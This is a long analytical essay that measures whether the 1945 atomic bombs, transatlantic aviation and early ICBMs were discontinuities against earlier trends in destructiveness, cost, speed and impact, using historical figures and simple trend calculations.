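The attack on Hiroshima destroyed 83 times as much area per bomber as the attack on Tokyo. No long series exists for this measure, but the size of the gain limits the possible verdicts. The jump was a discontinuity of at least ten years only if earlier progress was slower than about 53 percent a year, and a large one only if it was slower than about 4.5 percent. Bombers had surely improved faster than 4.5 percent a year since the First World War, so the jump was probably moderate. The gain is also smaller if one counts every aircraft in the mission. As Wellerstein (2014) describes in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, a weather plane flew ahead of each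 atomic attack, and one or two other B-29s accompanied the one with the bomb. Counting four aircraft reduces the gain over Tokyo to a factor of about 21.

The area destroyed per raid did not jump, since the March raid on Tokyo burned more than three times the area that the atomic bomb destroyed at Hiroshima. Whether deaths per raid jumped is less clear because the estimates vary widely. *Perdition*, an article about the firebombing of Tokyo, puts the raid's toll at about 100,000. Ord gives 70,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima and a total of 140,000 after five months, including later deaths from injuries and radiation.

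Even the higher figure for Hiroshima was hardly ahead of trend, because air raids had become deadlier at a terrible pace. The lecture notes give about 300 deaths for the bombing of Guernica in 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, and more than 40,000 for Hamburg in 1943. Taking the trend from Guernica to Tokyo:

Past rate: ln(100,000 ÷ 300) ÷ 7.9 years ≈ 0.74 per year

New gain: ln(140,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.34

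Jump: 0.34 ÷ 0.74 − 0.41 years ≈ 0.05 years

That is less than three weeks. Other published death tolls change the result by several months at most, and on the lowest figures Hiroshima set no record. The trend is short and reflects a growing willingness to bomb cities as well as better weapons, so it is a fair record of what people on the ground suffered but would be a poor guide to what engineers could do.

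Wellerstein thinks comparisons with the Tokyo raid make the atomic bomb look less deadly than it was. The raid killed at most 7 percent of the people in the areas it targeted, while the Hiroshima bomb killed between 26 and 46 percent of the city's people. Tokyo had a far larger population. Its residents could also hear hundreds of bombers coming and had some time to flee, whereas the few aircraft over Hiroshima looked like a routine flight.

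To compare the weapons on the same target, Wellerstein combined a 1940 population map of Tokyo with death rates at different distances from the Hiroshima explosion. He estimates that the Hiroshima bomb would have killed 213,000 to 344,000 people if dropped roughly where the fire raid was aimed, and up to 381,000 if dropped on a denser district one kilometre away. It would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fires burned. These rough figures ignore differences in buildings and time of day. Even at 381,000 deaths, the bomb would have been less than two years ahead of the trend from Guernica.

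#### Per dollar

The atomic bomb needed fewer aircraft but cost much more than the bombs it replaced, so whether it was cheaper overall depends on the cost of flying a B-29 to Japan and back. The table shows the cost per flight above which the atomic attack would have been cheaper, assuming ordinary bombs cost roughly $830 per ton. The first row uses Ord's cost for a uranium bomb, and the others use Sweeney's $25 million. The last row also uses the Survey's estimate of what the Nagasaki bomb could have done if hills had not sheltered much of the city.

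| Atomic attack | B-29s needed to match it | Break-even cost per flight, in wartime dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 210 | $456,000 |
| Nagasaki | 120 | $202,000 |
| Nagasaki bomb on an open site | 270 | $85,000 |

Aircraft losses alone would not have cost that much. In the ten days from 9 March, the Americans lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 flights, or 1.4 percent. At that rate, losses would have reached even $85,000 per flight only if a B-29 cost about $6 million, far more than any bomber of the time. Buying and maintaining aircraft, training crews and building island bases would have added a great deal. Grace thinks planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they carried, so the cost of delivering destruction might have changed more abruptly than the cost of energy. But the air force also spent $76 million preparing for atomic missions, including modifying bombers and training crews.

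General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, was certain that atomic bombs were cheaper than conventional bombing. In the 1946 book *One World or None*, he wrote that $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in a single day all the damage that the B-29s did to Japan. Time's *World War III Preview* quotes his conclusion that destruction had become "too cheap and easy".

The 93 city raids destroyed about 167 square miles, so Arnold's total of $200 million comes to $1.2 million per square mile. A $25 million bomb that destroyed as much as the one at Hiroshima would have cost $5.3 million per square mile. Arnold's total would have bought eight such bombs, enough to destroy about 38 square miles. He must have assumed that bombs would become much cheaper or more powerful. That was a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't show that the bombs of 1945 were cheap for the area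 they destroyed.

#### What counts as destroyed

Square miles are also an imperfect measure of military damage. In September 1945, Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, objected that a plan for the future atomic stockpile asked for too many bombs. In a memo in *Correspondence ("Top Secret") of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942–1946*, he argued that an attacker does not have to flatten a whole city to make it useless, and that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city.

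The Survey found much less damage to industry. Hiroshima's large factories, which stood on the edge of the city and accounted for 74 percent of its industrial output, were almost undamaged. The Survey thought they could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days. Trains were running through the city again after two days. The attack would therefore rate as much more destructive if measured by homes destroyed than by lost arms production.

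The two bombs also added little to the total destruction that American bombers were causing. The Survey estimated that matching the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have taken a total of 3,300 tons of conventional bombs. That is about 8 percent of the 42,700 tons that the Americans dropped on Japan in July 1945, and they planned to reach 115,000 tons a month.

### Strategic effect

Governments ultimately wanted to win wars, or to get their way without fighting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the strategic effect of nuclear weapons in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He concluded that atomic bombs were competitive in cost with firebombing during World War II, even including the Manhattan Project, and cost about a tenth as much by 1950. He also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, while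 a two-year lead would not. He thought the lead would have to be much longer for other technologies. He presented this as a rough picture and asked readers to correct it.

The wartime comparison is of cost per death, with about 100,000 deaths for each atomic bomb. For firebombing, Christiano takes £5,000 per death from a thesis and tentatively converts it to $10,000. Ord gives the wartime exchange rate as four dollars to the pound, which makes it $20,000. Assigning the whole $1.83 billion to the two bombs dropped on Japan gives about $9,000 per death, so the corrected exchange rate strengthens Christiano's case.

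The choice of raid can reverse the result. The Tokyo raid killed about 28 times as many people per bomber as the average raid on a Japanese city. If an average raid cost $20,000 per death and every flight cost the same, the Tokyo raid cost about $700 per death. The atomic bombs cost much more per death than that, unless we leave out the cost of developing them. But Tokyo was exceptional, and Wellerstein notes that later raids killed far fewer people, partly because they hit less crowded cities.

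Christiano's claim about 1950 depends mostly on the number of bombs. The United States had more than 100 by then, so each bomb's share of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $18 million. Each bomb also cost $25 million to make, which brings the total to $43 million, or $430 per death if a bomb kills 100,000 people, as he assumes. That is less than a twentieth of $10,000. Because the calculation leaves out the cost of aircraft and assumes that every bomb reaches a large city, the tenfold advantage Christiano claims seems a reasonable reading of his own figures.

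#### Was a four-year lead decisive?

The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Several people who replied to Christiano doubted that the United States could have used this lead to dominate the Soviet Union. The Americans had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, and one of these people put the number at barely a dozen, most of them unusable. Only slow bombers could deliver them, at a time when jet fighters were entering service. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe.

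American war plans from those years suggest the doubts were reasonable. A 1948 plan called HALFMOON called for 133 bombs to attack 70 Soviet cities, more than the United States had if the replies are right about the stockpile. Another plan was meant to cut Soviet industrial production by 40 percent, and its planners expected it to kill 2.7 million civilians. In 1949 a group of US naval officers condemned such plans as immoral, and also as futile because the Soviet Union could still overrun Europe.

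Another reader argued that the United States did have a decisive advantage, and that its stockpile was small because it chose not to exploit its lead. Had the Americans kept up wartime production and maintained their weapons, they could have fought for control of the air and then forced a surrender by destroying Moscow and the main centres of production. On this view, a dozen working bombs might have been enough. This is possible, but the argument relies on weapons that the United States might have built rather than those it had. It also assumes that the Soviet leadership would have surrendered after losses much smaller than those it had just endured against Germany.

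A different objection is that the bomb was not unusual, since a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or code-breaking might also have decided the Second World War. If so, a decisive four-year lead is weak evidence of a discontinuity, because ordinary technical progress was fast enough to produce such a lead.

#### Time per target

One respondent proposes measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead of energy per dollar. The respondent argues that energy per dollar hides the difference between a bombing campaign and a single mission, which mattered after 1945 because one bomber that got through could cripple a city.

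The atomic bomb made a single attack much faster. The Tokyo raid took about three hours, while the Hiroshima bomb did most of its damage to buildings within seconds, although the fires burned for longer. Over a whole campaign, however, the rate of attack depended on production. The Americans carried out the 93 conventional city raids in a little over five months, or roughly one every two days. At the end of the war, their plants were producing enough uranium for one bomb every two months. Plutonium bombs came faster, but the total for both kinds was only nine by the summer of 1946.

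In late 1945, a country that wanted to destroy sixty cities as quickly as possible would have done better with incendiary bombs than with atomic bombs. Atomic bombs became the faster option only once there were enough of them, and by the mid-1950s the US Air Force was reserving nearly all its bombers for nuclear weapons. Time per target is a useful measure because, unlike energy per dollar, it accounts for the need to get past defences. But the result depends on the number of targets, so anyone using the measure has to state that number.

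#### Japan's surrender

Historians still disagree about the largest claim for the bomb's impact, that it ended the war. Some give the bombs most of the credit. Others emphasise the Soviet Union's entry into the war on 9 August, which ended Japan's hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. Still others think that blockade and conventional bombing had already made Japan's defeat inevitable, leaving only the terms of surrender to be settled.

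The causes are hard to separate because both bombs and the Soviet attack came within four days. The Survey found that the six members of Japan's war council were evenly split over the Allied terms both before and after these events. But it also found that the prime minister used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring Emperor Hirohito into the discussion, and that Hirohito then decided to surrender. The bombs may therefore have mattered a great deal without changing the generals' minds.

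In the Survey's opinion, Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. If so, the bombs shortened the war by less than five months. This opinion calls for some caution, because the Survey's job was to assess air power and it gave air power much of the credit. American planners had feared that an invasion would take more than a year. Even a year's difference would be short by the standards of a technological discontinuity, though an enormous number of people could have died in that time.

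This estimate covers only the end of one war. Some people also credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, which would be a far greater effect, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

The verdicts on the bombs of 1945 are:

| Measure | Kind | Compared with earlier weapons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | Feature | About 4,500 times TNT, against a little under 2 | Large discontinuity of about 7,000 years |
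| Energy per dollar, without development | Value | Roughly level for plutonium, worse for uranium | No clear advance |
| Energy per dollar, with development | Value | About ten times as expensive as TNT | Step backwards |
| Area destroyed per bomber | Performance | 83 times the Tokyo raid, or 21 times counting the other aircraft | Probably a moderate discontinuity |
| Area destroyed per raid | Performance | Less than a third of the Tokyo raid | No advance |
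| Area destroyed per dollar | Value | Depends on the cost of bomber flights | Unclear |
| Time to destroy one city | Performance | Seconds for most of the blast damage, against about three hours | Abrupt, but no trend to measure it by |
| Time to destroy many cities | Performance | Slower than fire raids until production grew | No advance in 1945 |
| Deaths per raid | Impact | Similar to the Tokyo raid, or somewhat higher | Less than one year ahead |
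| Length of the war | Impact | Less than five months shorter, in the Survey's opinion | Disputed, and not measurable in years of progress |

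## Aviation: speed, range, cost and passengers carried

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, flying a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic travel speed. But the official airspeed record did not jump that year, and scheduled passenger service by plane across the North Atlantic did not begin for another twenty years.

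### The fastest aircraft

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 for manned aircraft that could take off under their own power. The series contains only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, was 19 years ahead of a trend that had risen by 16 miles per hour a year, a gain of just over 300 miles per hour. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year. At that pace the same gain would have taken less than two and a half years.

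The jump came more than a decade after the first jets flew. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, explain why a new engine was not enough. Jets removed the limit set by propellers, which lose thrust at high speed, but drag still rises steeply as a plane approaches the speed of sound. Swept-back wings delay that rise, but they had offered no advantage to slower aircraft, and the first military jets still had straight wings. This may be why the arrival of jet power in the 1940s did not produce a ten-year jump by itself.

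### The fastest crossing

The record for crossing the Atlantic looks very different. AI Impacts counts any trip that carried a person, or could have carried one, whether or not tickets were for sale.

| Year | Ship or aircraft | Speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
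| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, a military jet | 1,569 | 21 |

AI Impacts also lists a 1,465-year jump for Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, but doubts that technology had much to do with it, since Columbus already knew where he was going.

The last record by ship was about 26 knots, in 1909, so Alcock and Brown gained 80 knots in ten years. For this to put them 351 years ahead, liners must have been gaining about 0.22 knots a year:

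80 knots ÷ (351 + 10) years ≈ 0.22 knots per year

The SR-71 beat Concorde by 534 knots. This margin was nearly seven times the earlier one, but it amounted to far fewer years of progress, only 21, because the record was rising so fast by then.

The 1919 figure also depends on the choice of trend. A linear trend of about 0.3 knots a year, starting with the *Oregon* in 1884, reduces the jump to roughly 260 years of progress. An exponential trend from the same date gives 94 years, just below the threshold for a large discontinuity. The linear trend is the better choice because ships kept improving at a roughly constant rate in later crossings.

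### Why decades of progress arrived in one day

Planes did not suddenly become fast in 1919. They had been getting faster since 1903, but none of that progress could affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly far enough. Range was therefore a threshold, meaning a level that a technology has to reach on one dimension before its progress on another counts at all. Grace puts the distance at about 1,600 miles. (Alcock and Brown's speed and time imply about 1,700 nautical miles, so her figure is probably in nautical miles too.)

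Grace tests this explanation with the Wright brothers' first plane, the 1903 Flyer, which had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Liners averaged that speed by 1909, so even if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of them, too little to count as a discontinuity. Six years also overstates the lead, because it compares the plane's top speed with the liners' average over thousands of miles, and on equal terms the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

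Suppose aircraft speed rose evenly from the Flyer's 26 knots in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919, or 5 knots a year. The table shows how much smaller the jump would have been if planes had achieved the necessary range earlier.

| Year in which planes could first cross | Aircraft speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 6 |
| 1909 | 56 | 135 |
| 1914 | 81 | 243 |
| 1919 | 106 | 351 |

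Each year of delay adds about 22 years to the jump, because planes were improving by 5 knots a year and ships by only 0.22. If both had improved at the same rate, the delay would have made no difference.

If planes had been able to cross the Atlantic from the start, and had set a new record every year, the first few records would each have been around 20 years ahead of the trend for ships. AI Impacts would then have started a new, steeper trend. The record would have shown a lasting change of pace with a few moderate discontinuities at the start, rather than a jump of centuries. Because planes could not make the crossing for their first 16 years, the progress from those years appeared in the record all at once.

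The threshold was the range of a single hop. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew had flown the Atlantic in stages. Their longest hop took them more than halfway across the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days. That was slower than a liner, so the first aerial crossing was not an advance by AI Impacts' measure.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Ships held every record for crossing the Atlantic before 1919, so nobody could have predicted the jump from those records alone. Data on the speed of planes would have shown that their advantage over ships was growing, and data on their range would have given a rough date for the first crossing by plane. Grace makes this argument about the missiles that later crossed the Atlantic, but it seems to apply to planes as well.

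In 1903 planes flew only hundreds of feet. Taking 800 feet as the starting point, range grew about ten-thousandfold by 1919, doubling roughly every 14 months. At that rate, a forecaster did not need to know the required range precisely, because an Atlantic twice as wide would have delayed the crossing by only about 14 months.

This calculation uses the 1919 flight as one of its two data points, so it doesn't show that anyone could have fitted the curve in 1910. Growth that fast was also hard to rely on, because it could have stopped at any time. But some people did expect a crossing. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize before the First World War, and American backers were preparing a non-stop attempt in 1914. The war suspended the prize, and several teams prepared to compete for it after the fighting ended.

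The war may have affected the size of the jump in both directions. If it delayed a crossing that was already possible, it gave planes more time to pull ahead of ships. But it also produced the bomber that Alcock and Brown flew, so without the war planes might have reached the necessary range later. Either way, a forecaster could have been fairly confident of a large jump while unsure of its date and exact size.

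### Seats and operating costs

Speed is useful to an airline partly because a faster plane can make more trips. Multiplying a plane's seats by its cruising speed gives the seat-miles it can provide in an hour. The Boeing 247 of 1933 had 10 seats and cruised at 180 miles per hour, giving 1,800 seat-miles per hour. Rosenberg and colleagues report this measure alongside each airliner's direct operating cost in 1954 dollars. Their figures for the 747 are estimates.

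| Airliner | First year | Cruising speed (mph) | Seat-miles per hour | Cents per seat-mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 247 | 1933 | 180 | 1,800 | 7.75 |
| Boeing 307 | 1940 | 200 | 9,400 | 3.22 |
| De Havilland Comet | 1952 | 490 | 21,500 | 4.23 |
| Best piston airliners | About 1953 | 310 | 25,000 | 1.80 |
| Boeing 707 | 1959 | 580 | 73,000 | 1.72 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 590 | 218,000 | 0.72 |

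The Comet, the first jet airliner, was much faster than the best piston airliners but cost more than twice as much per seat-mile. Its cruising speed was about 28 years ahead of the trend from the Boeing 247 to the best piston airliners if that trend is linear and 17 years ahead if it is exponential, a moderate discontinuity in either case. Airlines accepted the higher cost at first because no other plane offered the same speed and comfort. They stopped flying the Comet after metal fatigue destroyed two of the planes, and by the time it returned, the 707 was about to enter service.

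The 707 has a much better claim to have changed air travel. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Era of Commercial Jets* dates a new era in commercial aviation to the 707 and its rival, the Douglas DC-8. Spencer's *Technology, Economics, and Corporate Strategy in US Air Transportation, 1946-73* calls the first American jets a "quantum jump" in productivity, because they had about twice the capacity and speed of existing piston planes.

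Whether that was a discontinuity in seat-miles per hour depends on the curve:

Linear trend, 1933 to 1953: 48,000 ÷ 1,160 per year − 6 years ≈ 35 years

Exponential trend, 1933 to 1953: ln(73,000 ÷ 25,000) ÷ 0.132 per year − 6 years ≈ 2 years

The three figures from before the jets lie close to a straight line, so a forecaster in 1953 could reasonably have expected linear growth and been astonished by the 707. But later data support the exponential curve, which predicts about 234,000 seat-miles per hour for 1970, close to the 747's 218,000, while the straight line predicts fewer than 45,000. Over the longer period, the 707 therefore looks like ordinary progress on a very steep trend.

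The 707 was slightly behind trend on cost. Operating costs had been falling by about 7 percent a year, and at that rate airlines could have expected the 707's cost per seat-mile about five years earlier. The 747's estimated cost was at most about four years ahead of trend.

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the same "apparent continuity across generations" of airliners. They suggest this is to be expected, because airlines won't buy a new kind of plane until it is cheap and useful enough to be a clear improvement. If so, a record of airliners in service leaves out most of the jets that were fast but too expensive. Air forces had been flying such jets for years before the first successful jet airliners, whose engines burned less fuel for the same thrust.

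Much of the progress came after a new type entered service. The 707's operating cost fell by nearly 9 percent a year in its first five years. Douglas lengthened the DC-8 to carry 251 passengers instead of 123, which was possible only because engines were becoming more powerful. Airlines also learned that jet engines could run much longer between overhauls than piston engines. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) names the Douglas DC series of the 1930s and the Boeing 707 as the industry's two major breakthroughs, but it also reports that costs fell as manufacturers sold more of these planes and their successors.

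#### Tushman and Anderson's airlines

Tushman and Anderson, who define a discontinuity by whether older technology can still compete, also studied aviation. According to AcaWiki, they looked at airlines, not aircraft manufacturers, and found no competence-destroying change. This is plausible even for the jet, because an airline that switched from propellers could still use its routes and much of its experience.

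The change to jets was harder on engine makers. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that companies specialising in piston engines played no prominent part in developing the jet. Whether the jet was competence-destroying therefore depends on which companies one considers.

Other researchers doubt that aviation or any other industry has produced a statistical discontinuity in performance. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) lists airlines among Tushman and Anderson's examples, but concludes that no known study demonstrates a statistically reliable jump in performance. It relies on work by Magee and others showing steady exponential improvement over long periods. The figures for seat-miles and cost fit that view fairly well. The Atlantic crossing record does not fit it, although Magee would probably object that the record compares two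 different technologies on a single route.

#### Costs per seat and costs per passenger

Cost per seat-mile counts empty seats as if someone were using them, which made the 747 and other wide-bodied jets look better than they were. Spencer reports that by 1973 passengers filled only 45 percent of the seats on wide-bodied planes. At that rate, the 747's estimated cost was about 1.6 cents for each mile that a passenger actually travelled:

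0.715 cents per seat-mile ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.59 cents per passenger-mile

An older jet costing just over 1 cent per seat-mile could match this with 64 percent of its seats full. The estimate also understated maintenance costs, which Spencer puts at about $65 an hour for each 747 engine, compared with $11 for most 707 and DC-8 engines. American Airlines took eight of its sixteen 747s out of service.

Better planes still saved a very large amount in total. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that carrying the airline traffic of 1964 with the planes of 1933 would have cost $8.3 billion instead of $1.7 billion, a social saving of $6.6 billion. As with the railroads, this figure probably overstates the benefit. If people would have spent the same total on flying at either price, and prices followed costs, the gain to travellers was about $2.7 billion.

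Fares also fell steadily, from an average of 34 cents a mile in 1940 to about 6 cents in 1974, in 1975 dollars, or by about 5 percent a year. Fares are an imperfect measure of technology, however, because a federal agency had to approve them and discouraged airlines from competing on price. The average fare also depends on how many passengers fly in each class. In Spencer's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, both first-class and coach fares rose between 1960 and 1970, yet the average fell from 6.1 to 5.8 cents a mile, presumably because more people were flying coach.

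### When passengers felt the difference

Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight did not give ordinary travellers a faster way to cross the Atlantic. If we measure how quickly a paying passenger could cross, liners would have held the record until the 1930s, when airships began carrying passengers. Pan American started scheduled flights by flying boat in 1939, but war soon interrupted civilian travel. According to *The Jetmakers*, transatlantic air service "began in earnest" in 1945 and 1946.

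The eventual gain was large. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives more than 10 days for the first regular steamships, in the late 1830s, and 4 days for the liners of the 1950s. The Constellation, a piston plane with a pressurised cabin, cut this to about 11 hours of flying in 1945, with two stops on the way. If the first steamships took only 10 days and liners already took 4 days by 1945, the calculation on an exponential trend is:

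Past rate: ln(10 ÷ 4) ÷ 107 years ≈ 0.0086 per year

Total gain: ln(96 hours ÷ 11 hours) ÷ 0.0086 ≈ 250 years

The gain shrinks to about 185 years if the first steamships took 14 days, because ships must then have improved faster. Airships and flying boats had already provided part of this gain, so passengers received it in stages between the 1930s and 1945, up to a quarter of a century after the record jumped. The first jets cut the flight to about 8 hours in 1958, and crossing times have changed little since, apart from supersonic flights.

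Passenger numbers measure impact, but a count of transatlantic air passengers cannot measure the first step because it starts at zero. The number of people crossing by any means avoids this problem, and so does the share who went by air. That share had to grow from nothing after 1919, and shipping companies began to abandon their transatlantic liner services only in the 1950s, more than thirty years after Alcock and Brown landed.

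The longer record of total US airline traffic includes a doubling within one year at the end of the Second World War, according to *The Jetmakers*. This was only about 1.3 years ahead of trend, because an index of airline output reported by Rosenberg and colleagues had been growing by about 35 percent a year since 1929, a rate that doubles output every 2.3 years.

Traffic kept growing quickly after that, from 7 billion passenger-miles in 1946 to 174 billion in 1973 by Spencer's figures, or about 12.6 percent a year. (He prints the figures as millions, which must be a slip, because the airlines' revenue would then have been hundreds of times too high for their fares.) At that rate, traffic would have had to nearly quadruple in a single year to be ten years ahead of the trend. Air travel changed how people lived within a generation, but traffic grew so quickly and steadily that hardly any single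 event could have registered as a discontinuity.

### Concorde

A jump in speed in 1919 came long before planes carried large numbers of passengers, and Concorde never carried large numbers. It crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots in 1973, 19 years ahead of trend. The data have a fifteen-year gap before that flight, but AI Impacts finds that the jump would still be around twenty years even if a plausible record is missing from the gap.

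Range may have mattered again, because sustaining high speed across an ocean is a different task from a short record run. The official airspeed record rose by about 1,160 miles per hour between 1956 and 1965, and Concorde averaged only 1,190 over the Atlantic, so much faster aircraft had existed for years. AI Impacts suggests another possible reason. Aviators seem to have cared less about Atlantic records than shipping companies, which had competed hard for the title of fastest liner and made mostly gradual progress. The fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner, in 1979, used a plane from 1965, and the captain described it as more or less a spur-of-the-moment attempt. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that measures jump more often when people neglect them.

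In the late 1960s, aviation experts expected supersonic travel to become standard on international routes in the following decade. Supersonic passenger service began in 1976 but never accounted for more than a tiny share of travel, and it ended in 2003 because it cost too much and used too much fuel. With about 100 seats at its record speed, Concorde could provide around 119,000 seat-miles an hour, little more than half as many as the 747. The 747 was only 10 miles per hour faster than the 707, and despite its early losses it did far more than Concorde to shape air travel.

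### What a forecaster could have learned in 1919

A shipping company deciding in 1919 whether to order a new liner needed to know when planes would take its passengers. The new crossing record showed that planes could cross four times as fast as ships, but it was a poor guide to that date, and a company that gave up liners because of it would have missed decades of business. Costs and capacity were more relevant, but there was hardly any trend to extrapolate because commercial passenger flying began only that year, mostly with converted military planes. For years afterward, American operators struggled to stay in business by carrying passengers without government payments for carrying mail. The record might have been more useful to a navy or a newspaper, which could gain a great deal from getting one person or a small package across quickly.

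| Measure | Kind | What happened | What a forecaster could conclude in 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Feature | One moderate jump, in 1956 | Planes were improving steadily, and 1919 was nothing special |
| Range of planes | Feature | Doubled about every 14 months from 1903 to 1919 | Longer flights, or heavier loads over the same distance, might soon follow |
| Fastest Atlantic crossing | Performance | Large jump of 351 years in 1919 | Planes could now beat ships, but perhaps only with a tiny load |
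| Crossing time for a paying passenger | Performance | Up to about 250 years of progress, in stages until 1945 | Ships were still the only choice |
| Seat-miles per hour | Performance | Roughly exponential growth from 1933 to 1970 | Too early for a trend |
| Operating cost per seat-mile | Value | Mostly steady fall; the Comet was a step backwards | Too early for a trend, and no sign that flying could pay without subsidy |
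| Airline traffic | Impact | Very fast growth without a ten-year jump | Almost nobody was flying yet |

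## Long-range weapons: speed, readiness and military effect

In 1957 the Soviet Union began testing the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 could cross the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of trend. The previous discontinuity was the Lockheed Constellation's 288 knots in 1945.

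AI Impacts is unsure of the missile's speed but thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots. An average below 2,314 knots would have made the jump less than a century. If the Constellation's record is the starting point, that limit implies a past rate of about 18 knots a year:

Past rate: (2,314 − 288) ÷ (100 + 12) years ≈ 18.1 knots per year

Jump at 5,000 knots: (5,000 − 288) ÷ 18.1 − 12 years ≈ 248 years

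Jump at 10,000 knots: (10,000 − 288) ÷ 18.1 − 12 years ≈ 525 years

Flights by early American missiles suggest that 10,000 knots is about right, or slightly high. According to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*, a Minuteman flew 4,600 miles in 25 minutes in 1961, an average of about 9,600 knots. The Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)* reports that an Atlas flew 6,788 miles in 43 minutes, an average of about 8,200 knots.

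The 1957 date is a little early. The Federation of American Scientists reports that on the first R-7 flights the nose cone hit the body of the missile after separating and broke up on its way down. A redesigned nose cone worked in tests between March and July 1958, so the R-7 probably could not have delivered a warhead in 1957. Grace dates the jump to 1958, which changes its size by only a year.

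### Why a missile that crosses an ocean must be fast

The aircraft that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 had gained speed and range separately. A ballistic missile gets its range from its speed. Over flat ground, and ignoring air resistance, the farthest it can go is:

Range = v² ÷ g

Here v is the missile's speed when its engines stop and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A launch angle of 45 degrees gives the longest range, and doubling the speed quadruples the range. AI Impacts uses this formula to show that a missile with a forward speed of 2,314 knots would come down within 300 kilometres.

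Over longer distances the ground curves away beneath the missile, so it needs less speed than the simple formula gives. The minimum becomes:

v² = g × R × 2s ÷ (1 + s), where s = sin(distance ÷ 2R)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. The table applies this formula to four distances, ignoring air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the time the engines are running. The last column uses the past rate of 18.1 knots a year.

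| Distance | Speed when engines stop | Flight time | Average speed over the ground | Jump in 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 km, about the range of a German V-2 | 3,400 knots | 4 minutes | 2,400 knots | None; it can't cross |
| 3,150 km, Newfoundland to Ireland | 9,600 knots | 15 minutes | 6,600 knots | 340 years |
| 5,500 km, New York to London | 11,800 knots | 22 minutes | 8,100 knots | 420 years |
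| 7,500 km, Moscow to New York | 13,000 knots | 27 minutes | 9,000 knots | 470 years |

Even the shortest crossing therefore requires a missile more than three centuries ahead of the trend for aircraft. A missile could take longer by flying a higher arc, but that would need a more powerful rocket. Once engineers had chosen a ballistic missile, a large discontinuity in crossing speed was practically certain, and only its timing was uncertain.

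The choice of a ballistic missile was not inevitable. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, describes a Soviet decree of May 1954 that also ordered work on winged missiles of intercontinental range. One of them, the Burya, flew nearly 1,800 kilometres in 33 minutes in 1959, an average of about 1,770 knots. It completed two flights of 6,500 kilometres in 1960. If the Burya had been the first missile able to cross the Atlantic, the jump would have been much smaller:

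Jump in 1960: (1,770 − 288) ÷ 18.1 − 15 years ≈ 67 years

That is a moderate discontinuity. The Soviet government cancelled the Burya partly because it took more than two hours to reach its target and flew low enough for defenders to shoot it down.

As with aircraft before 1919, the Atlantic record left out earlier progress. The V-2 of the Second World War reached about 3,400 knots, nearly twelve times the Constellation's speed, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Measured by speed at engine cutoff, the R-7 was about four times as fast as a rocket from 15 years earlier. That is rapid progress, but far less abrupt than the change from 288 knots to 10,000 in the Atlantic record.

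### From order to arrival

Moscow is about 4,050 nautical miles from New York. An aircraft flying at 288 knots would take 14 hours to make the trip, and a missile averaging 10,000 knots would take 24 minutes. But a commander who needs a weapon at short notice cares about the total time from order to impact, including the time needed to prepare the missile.

The R-7's great weakness was its long preparation time. Its engines burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could not leave the missile fuelled. Siddiqi reports that fuelling took eight to ten hours at best. The Federation of American Scientists gives about ten hours for a launch from normal readiness, and Air Power Australia, a defence analysis site, puts fuelling and launch preparation at nearly a day.

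With ten hours of preparation, an R-7 would have arrived about 10.4 hours after the order. A jet flying at the 490 miles per hour of the Comet airliner, and refuelling on the way, could have covered the distance in about nine and a half. Dividing the distance by the total time gives an effective speed that we can compare with the old trend:

Effective speed: 4,050 nautical miles ÷ 10.4 hours ≈ 389 knots

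Jump in 1960: (389 − 288) ÷ 18.1 − 15 years ≈ −9 years

The R-7 was about nine years behind trend when it entered service. This comparison favours aircraft because it leaves out the time needed to get them off the ground, but adding a few hours of preparation would still not produce a large jump.

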